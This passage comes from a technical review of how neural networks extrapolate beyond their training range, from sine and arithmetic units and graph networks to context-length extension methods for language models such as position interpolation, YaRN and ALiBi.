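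FANs also did better on ordinary tasks. In transformers that forecast time series such as weather and traffic, replacing the standard layers with FAN layers reduced the average squared error from 0.994 to 0.839. Dong and colleagues suggest that many tasks contain hidden periodic patterns.

Jeong and Kim (2025) found a different explanation in *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?*. They trained small networks to distinguish noisy sine waves from pure noise. After six passes through the training data, replacing a quarter of the ReLUs with sines raised accuracy from 73% to 81%, but replacing them with cosines lowered it from 76% to 68%. Tanh and a sine cut off after half a wave worked as well as the full sine, so the sine's repetition can't be the reason. The sine helped because of its slope near zero, which kept units learning when ReLUs would have become stuck at an output of zero. After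 60 passes, the advantage of the sines was no longer statistically significant.

These were classification tests on familiar kinds of signals, so they don't contradict the plots of extrapolated waves. When the network's input is x, a unit sin(wx) repeats as x grows. In a deeper layer or a language model, the unit repeats only as its own input grows, and Jeong and Kim found that these inputs mostly stayed within the first half wave. So better scores on such tasks are poor evidence that a network has learned anything periodic.

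Sine and cosine waves can also be used as inputs, as in the (sin x, cos x) map discussed earlier, but a fixed set of frequencies suits only some signals. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) gave an MLP sines and cosines with frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They trained it on inputs from 0 to 0.7 and tested it from 0.7 to 1. It continued signals with 24 cycles between 0 and 1 but failed on signals with 22.6. This may be because all the input waves except the slowest repeat every 0.5, as does any signal with an even number of cycles. Giving the network the binary digits of x worked in both cases, though Powell and colleagues leave open why. Both encodings did much worse with 17 cycles.

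### Units that add and multiply

Arithmetic is a natural test of extrapolation because the rules are the same for all numbers. The neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, which Trask and colleagues introduced in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), has one path for adding and another for multiplying. *Stealing Black-Box Functionality Using The Deep Neural Tree Architecture* (2020) gives the formulas as

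a = Σ wᵢxᵢ and m = exp(Σ wᵢ·log(|xᵢ| + ε)),

with ε a tiny number that avoids the logarithm of zero. A learned gate g between 0 and 1 mixes the two paths into the output g·a + (1-g)·m.

With inputs 3 and 5 and both weights equal to 1, the adding path gives 8 and the multiplying path gives 15, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers. With weights 1 and -1, the adding path gives the difference, -2, and the multiplying path gives the quotient, 0.6.

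The weights need to be almost exact. If both are 1.01 instead of 1, the unit's result for 3 × 5 is 2.7% too large, and its result for 3,000 × 5,000 is 18% too large. Each weight is therefore the product of a tanh and a sigmoid, tanh(p)·σ(q), where p and q are the numbers that training adjusts. This product flattens out near -1, 0 and 1, so weights tend to settle there. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) explains that a weight of 1 stands for addition and -1 for subtraction.

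When training succeeds, a NALU is very accurate outside the training range. In the original tests, the error for squaring a number was 0.0 with a NALU, 47.0 with a capped version of the ReLU and 25.1 with no activation function. Several standard networks did well on these tasks inside the training range, but none did outside it.

Training often fails, however. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) argue that an average error is hard to interpret because it isn't clear how small it has to be before the network has learned the operation. They counted successful runs instead, across 4,800 experiments with different starting weights and conditions, and found that arithmetic, especially multiplication, was difficult to learn consistently. According to *Neural Power Units* (2020), a NALU's chance of success can fall below 20% for addition and multiplication,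 and division is practically impossible to learn.

*Neural Power Units* attributes the NALU's problems to its logarithm. The logarithm's slope is 1/x, so a small change in an input near zero can change the result greatly. The absolute value in the formula also discards the sign, so a NALU multiplies -3 and 5 to get 15. The paper's proposed unit uses complex numbers to keep the sign. The logarithm of -3 is log 3 + iπ, and exp(log 3 + iπ + log 5) is -15. The paper also tests an improved NALU that has separate weights for the two paths and restarts training when the loss stops falling, but this did only slightly better than the original.

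Madsen and Johansen's later multiplication unit avoids logarithms, so it can handle negative inputs. It multiplies the factors wᵢxᵢ + 1 - wᵢ, where each weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes the input in the product, and a weight of 0 turns the factor into 1, so the input has no effect. A separate unit handles addition and subtraction with weights between -1 and 1, and an extra term in the loss pushes those weights towards whole numbers. Because each unit's operation is fixed, the network no longer has to learn whether a unit should add or multiply, but someone has to choose in advance.

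The equation learners described in the section on rational units instead offer several operations side by side. This makes the true formula more likely to be available, but it also allows more wrong formulas that fit the data.

### Networks built from products

Polynomial networks multiply layers together. In the version Wu and colleagues analyse, each layer computes ReLUs of the original input and multiplies them, element by element, by the previous layer's values. Far enough out in a fixed direction, each ReLU is either zero or a straight line, so a product of N of them is a polynomial of degree at most N. Wu and colleagues prove the same bound for the trained network in the NTK limit, so the designer can cap how fast the output grows far from the training data by choosing N.

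They also state that a degree-2 network recovers any quadratic function exactly from d perpendicular inputs and their negatives, the training set that was enough for a linear function. That can't be right for every quadratic. With two variables, x₁x₂ equals zero at (1,0), (0,1), (-1,0) and (0,-1), and so does the zero function, so no network can distinguish the two using only these four points. Linear functions don't have this problem, because their values along the axes determine them everywhere.

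In the experiments, a product network extrapolated x₁² + x₂² well when its training data covered all directions, but failed when both inputs were always positive. On the cubic x³ + x² - 10x + 5, a product network came much closer to the true curve outside the data than an ordinary network, which continued in a straight line. Wu and colleagues also show a product network following the bends of cos(2x) for some distance outside the data. It can't follow them indefinitely, because a polynomial that isn't constant eventually grows without limit.

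Products also helped with images. Wu and colleagues trained networks to do arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits, using 90 of the 100 possible pairs. On the other ten pairs, adding products to a convolutional network raised the share of exactly correct answers from 62% to 83%. When answers that were off by one also counted, the two networks scored 95% and 96%, so the products mostly made the answers more precise. Only the combinations were new in this test, because the digits were all familiar from training.

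### Finding the smallest or largest value

A Snake network must learn a frequency and a NALU must learn which operation to use, but taking the minimum of several numbers involves no adjustable weights. If a designer builds that operation into a network, training can't introduce errors into it. Xu and colleagues used this to explain why graph neural networks sometimes extrapolate well even though they are made of MLPs.

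A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. A graph neural network stores numbers for each node and updates them in rounds. In each round, an MLP computes a message from each of a node's neighbours, and the node combines the messages, usually by adding them. A final step, the readout, combines the numbers from all the nodes into one answer.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest paths in a similar way. In each round, a node looks at every neighbour, adds the length of the connecting road to the neighbour's current distance from the start, and keeps the smallest total:

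new distance of u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance of v + length of the road from v to u).

Suppose the start has roads of length 2 to town A and 6 to town B, and a road of length 3 joins A and B. After one round, the distances are 2 and 6. The next round compares 6 with 2 + 3, the length of the route through A, and lowers B's distance to 5. If every road were ten times as long, the same steps would give 20 and 50.

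If the graph network takes the minimum of its messages, its MLP only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions when the training data cover enough directions. If the network sums its messages instead, the MLPs have to approximate the minimum themselves, and they generally fail outside the training range because their outputs become linear there.

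Xu and colleagues propose that a network can extrapolate well if its architecture or inputs already contain the necessary nonlinear steps, so that its MLPs only have to learn linear functions. They call this general rule linear algorithmic alignment.

They prove a simple case, finding the maximum degree of a graph, which is the largest number of edges at any node. If every node starts with the number 1, adding up the messages from a node's neighbours can count its edges, and the remaining step is to take the largest count. A network that also uses a sum for the readout does not extrapolate well, but one with a maximum readout learns the correct function in the NTK limit, provided that the training graphs vary enough. Unlike the theorem for Snake, this result is about what a network learns in training.

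The variety matters because uniform graphs allow other answers. If every node in every training graph has four edges, a network that always answers 4 fits perfectly. The precise condition concerns four numbers for each graph:

- the largest degree
- the smallest degree
- the largest degree times the number of nodes that have it
- the smallest degree times the number of nodes that have it

The training set must contain at least four graphs for which these lists of numbers are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others.

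In the experiments, the training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs had 50 to 100. Networks with a maximum readout had much smaller errors than those with a sum. The maximum-readout networks did well after training on trees and varied random graphs, and worse after training on rings or on graphs where every node had four edges. They also did well after training on complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other. Xu and colleagues say the theorem predicts this, but complete graphs don't meet its condition, because their largest and smallest degrees are always equal. The condition is sufficient in the theorem's setting, but the experiments suggest it isn't necessary in practice.

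For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues trained on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and road lengths from 1 to 5, and tested on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and lengths up to 10. Taking the minimum again worked much better than adding. For this task, training on very sparse or very dense graphs led to larger errors than training on graphs in between. They suspect that the extremes allow simpler, wrong solutions. In a chain of towns, for example, there is only one route between any two towns, so the network never has to choose.

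The test graphs were larger, but their shortest paths were limited to three edges because the network had only three rounds and information moves one edge per round. Building in the minimum helps with longer edges and larger graphs, but paths with more edges also require more rounds.

### Gravity as an input

The nonlinear step can also go into the input. In the n-body problem, the task is to predict the velocities of several stars a moment later from their masses, positions and velocities. Gravity changes the velocity of star u at a rate proportional to

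Σ mᵥ·(xᵥ - xᵤ)/|xᵥ - xᵤ|³,

where the sum runs over the other stars v, with masses mᵥ and positions xᵥ. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network on systems of three stars that were always at least 30 metres apart in their simulation. They tested it at distances of 1 to 20 metres, and separately with masses up to twice as large. The change in distance is severe, because the pull at 10 metres is nine times as strong as at 30 metres.

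With masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the network extrapolated poorly to both new distances and new masses. Xu and colleagues then computed each term of the sum in advance and attached it to the edge between the two stars. These terms add no information, since they can be computed from the other inputs, but with them the network has to learn only additions and multiplications by constants. Its errors outside the training range became much smaller.

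The new inputs contain almost the whole law of gravity, so this test doesn't show that a network can discover such a law. The new inputs helped much less inside the training range, because the MLPs could approximate the curved law well enough there without them.

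## Text positions beyond the trained length in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens come from a fixed list, but their positions can lie outside the range of the training data. If all training texts have at most 2,048 tokens, position 3,000 never occurs in them. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied this case in LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with this limit.

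Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. On a collection of books, the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, which is comparable to that of an untrained model.

### How a score depends on distance

Transformers combine information from different positions through attention. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The score between a token and an earlier one is the inner product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key. Attention gives each earlier token a weight proportional to e^score and averages the tokens' values using these weights. This step ignores word order, so designers have to supply positions separately. The original transformer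 added sines and cosines of the position to each token's numbers.

LLaMA uses rotary encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns arrow j by the angle mθⱼ, where m is the token's position. The inner product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Moving both tokens along by 50 positions turns both arrows equally and leaves the score unchanged. The positions therefore matter only through the distance s between the tokens:

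a(s) = Σ [Aⱼ·cos(θⱼs) + Bⱼ·sin(θⱼs)].

For a query pair (q₁, q₂) and a key pair (k₁, k₂), A is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and B is q₁k₂ - q₂k₁. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, each sum has 64 such pairs, and θ falls from 1 to about 0.0001 radians per token across them.

The attention score is therefore a basis expansion, a weighted sum of fixed waves. The coefficients depend on the two tokens and the learned weights. Training constrains the sum only when the tokens are less than 2,048 positions apart.

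### Three waves fitted to three points

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the training distances run from 0 to 10, the available waves are cos(s/10), cos(s/20) and cos(s/40), and the score should be 1 at s = 0, 0 at s = 5 and 1 at s = 10. Solving three linear equations gives

a(s) = 187.4·cos(s/10) - 879.7·cos(s/20) + 693.3·cos(s/40).

The coefficients are large because the three waves look very similar between 0 and 10, so fitting a small dip requires large terms that nearly cancel. At larger distances, these terms stop cancelling. The last column shows the score computed after dividing every distance by 4.

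| Distance | Score | Score after dividing the distance by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 55 | 0 |
| 40 | 618 | 1 |

Unlike a polynomial fitted to Runge's function, this sum is bounded by 1,760, the sum of its coefficients' absolute values. But attention weights are proportional to e^score, so a token at distance 20 would get more than 10²³ times the weight of any token within the training range.

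Such scores would also explain why, as Chen and colleagues note, a model with a limit of 2,048 tokens can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the relevant fact is at position 2,900. The model was trained on distances of 100 tokens, but tokens more than 2,048 positions back could outweigh the nearby ones.

### Squeezing positions into the old range

Chen and colleagues fitted a similar curve using all 64 of LLaMA's frequencies and random target values. The curve's values stayed within about ±1 up to distance 2,048, but exceeded 8,000 at longer distances. Almost every set of random targets gave this result. However, the coefficients came from fitting a curve rather than training a model, and a penalty on large coefficients could prevent these large values. The fit shows that huge attention scores are possible, but the evidence that real models fail comes from their perplexity.

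Position interpolation keeps all distances between tokens within the trained range by scaling them down. It replaces a(s), the attention score at distance s, with a(Ls/L′), where L is the old maximum length and L′ the new one. When LLaMA is extended from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, for example, the positions become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on. Fractional positions are possible because LLaMA encodes position by rotating vectors, which can turn by any angle.

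Chen and colleagues support this with two bounds. Between two neighbouring whole-number distances, the score deviates from a straight line by at most about d·H/295, where d is the number of entries in a query (128 here) and H is the size of the largest coefficient. Their bound for scores at any distance is at least 2d·H, about 600 times larger.

This compares upper limits, not actual scores, and the limits apply to different quantities. The first limits how far a score can deviate from a line between two scores that the proof assumes to be reasonable, and the second limits the score itself. The second is also looser than necessary. The score is a sum of 64 terms, each no larger than H, so it can't exceed 64·H at any distance. With that limit, the ratio falls below 200. The limits do show that fractional positions are safe if the whole-number ones are.

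Safe scores can still be wrong. In the example, the score at distance 5 changes from 0 to 0.92, and the model has to adapt to such changes. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the models a little further on texts of the new length. These are the perplexities on books for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| New length | No further training | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 16.1 | 7.12 | 6.95 |
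| 16,384 | 112 | 7.05 | 6.83 |

Only the column without further training measures extrapolation to longer texts. Perplexity in that column is far below 1,000 but still poor. After 200 steps of further training, the models have a lower perplexity than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens.

Further training worked much less well without interpolation. Chen and colleagues tested how far back a model could find a five-digit number hidden in filler text. After 10,000 training steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, the model without interpolation could retrieve the number from only 2,560 tokens back. With interpolation, a model could retrieve it from the full 8,192 tokens back after 200 steps. The model without interpolation still had a respectable-looking perplexity of 7.69 at 8,192 tokens, so a model can predict long texts fairly well while making little use of their distant parts.

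### Rescaled frequencies

Position interpolation also moves the positions of neighbouring tokens closer together, which makes the model less accurate on short texts. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% after extension to 8,192 tokens and to 64.7% after extension to 32,768.

In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) reduced this drawback by treating fast and slow waves differently. LLaMA was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its fastest wave completes 326 turns within that range, so longer distances bring it no new angles. But 23 of the 64 waves don't complete even one turn, so they reach unfamiliar angles in longer texts.

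For LLaMA, YaRN slows the waves that complete less than one turn by the full extension factor, leaves those with more than 32 turns unchanged, and blends the two rules for those in between. As a result, 17 of the 64 waves keep their original speed, which preserves the order of nearby words. YaRN also makes attention more selective by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows slowly with the extension and is about 1.6 for texts 16 times as long.

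Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context length with 400 training steps on segments of about 64,000 tokens, then doubled the extension factor and trained for another 200 steps on segments of the same length. The final model worked at 128,000 tokens, twice the length of any text it had trained on. It extrapolated in text length but not in the angles of the slow waves, because the rescaling keeps those angles within the range of the original training.

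### A penalty that grows with distance

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi, which predates these methods and uses no waves. ALiBi subtracts m·s from each attention score, where s is the distance and m is a fixed slope. A transformer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head has its own slope. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

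The linear penalty makes attention weights decay exponentially with distance, because it multiplies each token's weight by e^(-ms), where ms is the slope times the distance. With a slope of 1/2, a token 20 positions back keeps 0.005% of its weight. With a slope of 1/256, a token 1,024 positions back keeps 2%, but one 10,000 positions back keeps about 10⁻¹⁷. This prevents distant tokens from overwhelming nearby ones, but it also leaves them with almost no influence unless their keys match the query extremely well.

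In small models trained on 512 tokens, perplexity improved for up to 20 extra tokens with the original sine and cosine encoding and for up to 200 with rotary encoding. With ALiBi, perplexity was still improving beyond 12,000 tokens. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, ALiBi did best at about twice the training length and remained good up to 10,000 tokens.

A model's perplexity can improve when it is given more text, even if it ignores everything far back. Press and colleagues cut the test texts into segments, and the first tokens of each segment are hard to predict because little text comes before them. Longer segments contain a smaller share of these tokens, which improves the average. Press and colleagues found that this effect largely explains ALiBi's advantage over the original encoding.

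### No position encoding

A transformer can learn something about positions without position encoding because each token attends only to earlier ones. The first token has none before it, while the thousandth averages over many, and later layers can use this difference. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that models without position encoding develop internal position signals. Past the trained length, these signals leave their usual range and attention collapses, so removing the encoding doesn't solve the extrapolation problem. The paper's remedy is again interpolation, applied to the internal signals.

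Another option is to remove the encoding only after the main training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that position encoding helps a model learn but later prevents it from handling longer texts. After dropping the encoding, the method briefly retrains the model at the original text length. The model then works on longer texts without having trained on any.

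### A task where only position matters

Aguilar and colleagues tested position encodings on a task designed to isolate them. The tokens were random, and the correct label depended only on the position, repeating every P tokens. They compared a transformer with Mamba and S4D, two models that read a text in order and carry a summary of fixed size from token to token. Training covered four repetitions and the test covered the next two. With 256 possible labels, guessing is wrong 99.6% of the time. These are the error rates beyond the training range for P = 64:

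| Position encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine with period P | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original sines and cosines | 98.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Rotary | 90.3% | – | – |
| Learned separately for each position | 97.7% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| None | 98.4% | 97.9% | 82.7% |

With every encoding in the table, the networks fit the training range perfectly. Only the encoding with the correct period also worked outside it, with errors of at most 0.2% for every period in the main comparison. The original and rotary encodings are also made of periodic waves, but the networks could fit four repetitions without using a wave of the right period.

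Increasing the repetitions of the same pattern in training to 32 reduced rotary encoding's error outside the training range to 46%. S4D with a small internal state was an exception to the need for an encoding. With P = 512, it made no errors inside or outside the training range without one, probably because its state can itself oscillate with a fixed period. With a larger state, it failed both inside and outside the range.

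In ordinary language, unlike in this task, the correct prediction rarely depends on a token's exact position, so the 90% error here doesn't measure how often rotary encoding fails on long texts. The successful encoding also received the period in advance, like the network that received sin x and cos x as inputs.

### How current models reach a million tokens

Recent models handle long texts mainly by training on longer ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open models trained first on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then on 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million. Handling a million-token text therefore doesn't require these models to extrapolate in length.

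Kimi K3, another open model, also has a window of one million tokens, according to its developer, Moonshot AI. It has no position encoding. Most of its layers carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and a gate controls how quickly old information fades. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the model's technical report supports the window with benchmark scores, not with measurements of how attention behaves at that length. The research notes *Kimi K3* list four training stages, with text lengths rising from 8,000 tokens to one million, so the scores aren't evidence that a model without position encoding can extrapolate.

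Training at full length doesn't make performance equal at all lengths. On MRCR, a test of finding the right passage in a long text, DeepSeek-V4's scores were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At one million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* reports these results for its larger model and two closed ones:

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
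| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

CorpusQA, which is closer to real use, tests models with questions about a large collection of documents. All three models did worse on it than on MRCR. Reasoning before answering raised scores substantially. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA at the same input length.

### Reading longer texts and solving longer problems

Length generalisation means performing well on inputs longer than those in training. When a model reads a longer text, its predictions must not break down, and it must still find the information it needs. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that this ability can get worse as training goes on. With weight decay, a standard method that pulls weights towards zero, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then fell. Without it, the peak came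 at 44,000 steps, with a 55% higher score on a recall test, but the score later fell to almost half.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped substantially. The paper suggests that the models overfit to the training length. Weight decay made results worse, which is surprising because penalising large coefficients prevented the blow-up in Chen and colleagues' curve fit. But weight decay acts on the network's weights and doesn't directly limit the products of queries and keys.

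Solving longer problems is harder than reading longer text because the model also has to continue a procedure correctly. A model may read two 1,000-digit numbers correctly and still add them wrongly. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that success varies by problem, and that larger models or more examples often don't determine whether a model succeeds. It describes a 2025 proof that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly the problems that a simple formal language called C-RASP can express. The proof assumes an idealised way of choosing the model from the data, so ordinary training may still fail on those problems.

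Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) found in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. Several procedures may fit the same short examples and differ only on long inputs, just as a sine and a polynomial can both fit data from a short interval.

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. But longer problems usually need more steps, so the written reasoning can exceed the trained length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that with standard position encodings and a fixed set of tokens, the theoretical gain from chain of thought disappears if the model must also generalise to longer reasoning. The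 model is then limited to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

The main obstacles to handling inputs longer than those in training are copying text repeatedly and finding the latest occurrence of an item. If the set of tokens can grow with the problem, a transformer can overcome both and imitate any step-by-step computation on these longer inputs. In experiments by Kraus and colleagues, adding signpost tokens to mark places in the reasoning improved results on hard problems.

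A model can also avoid long inputs by summarising its reasoning. It works through a segment, writes a summary, and starts the next segment from that summary. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the total reasoning grew orders of magnitude longer than in the training examples, while each segment stayed about as long as in training. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than true length generalisation, which remains hard to achieve reliably for inputs many times longer than those in training. Like position interpolation, summarising keeps each input within the trained range, but it works only if the summaries retain everything needed for the next segment.
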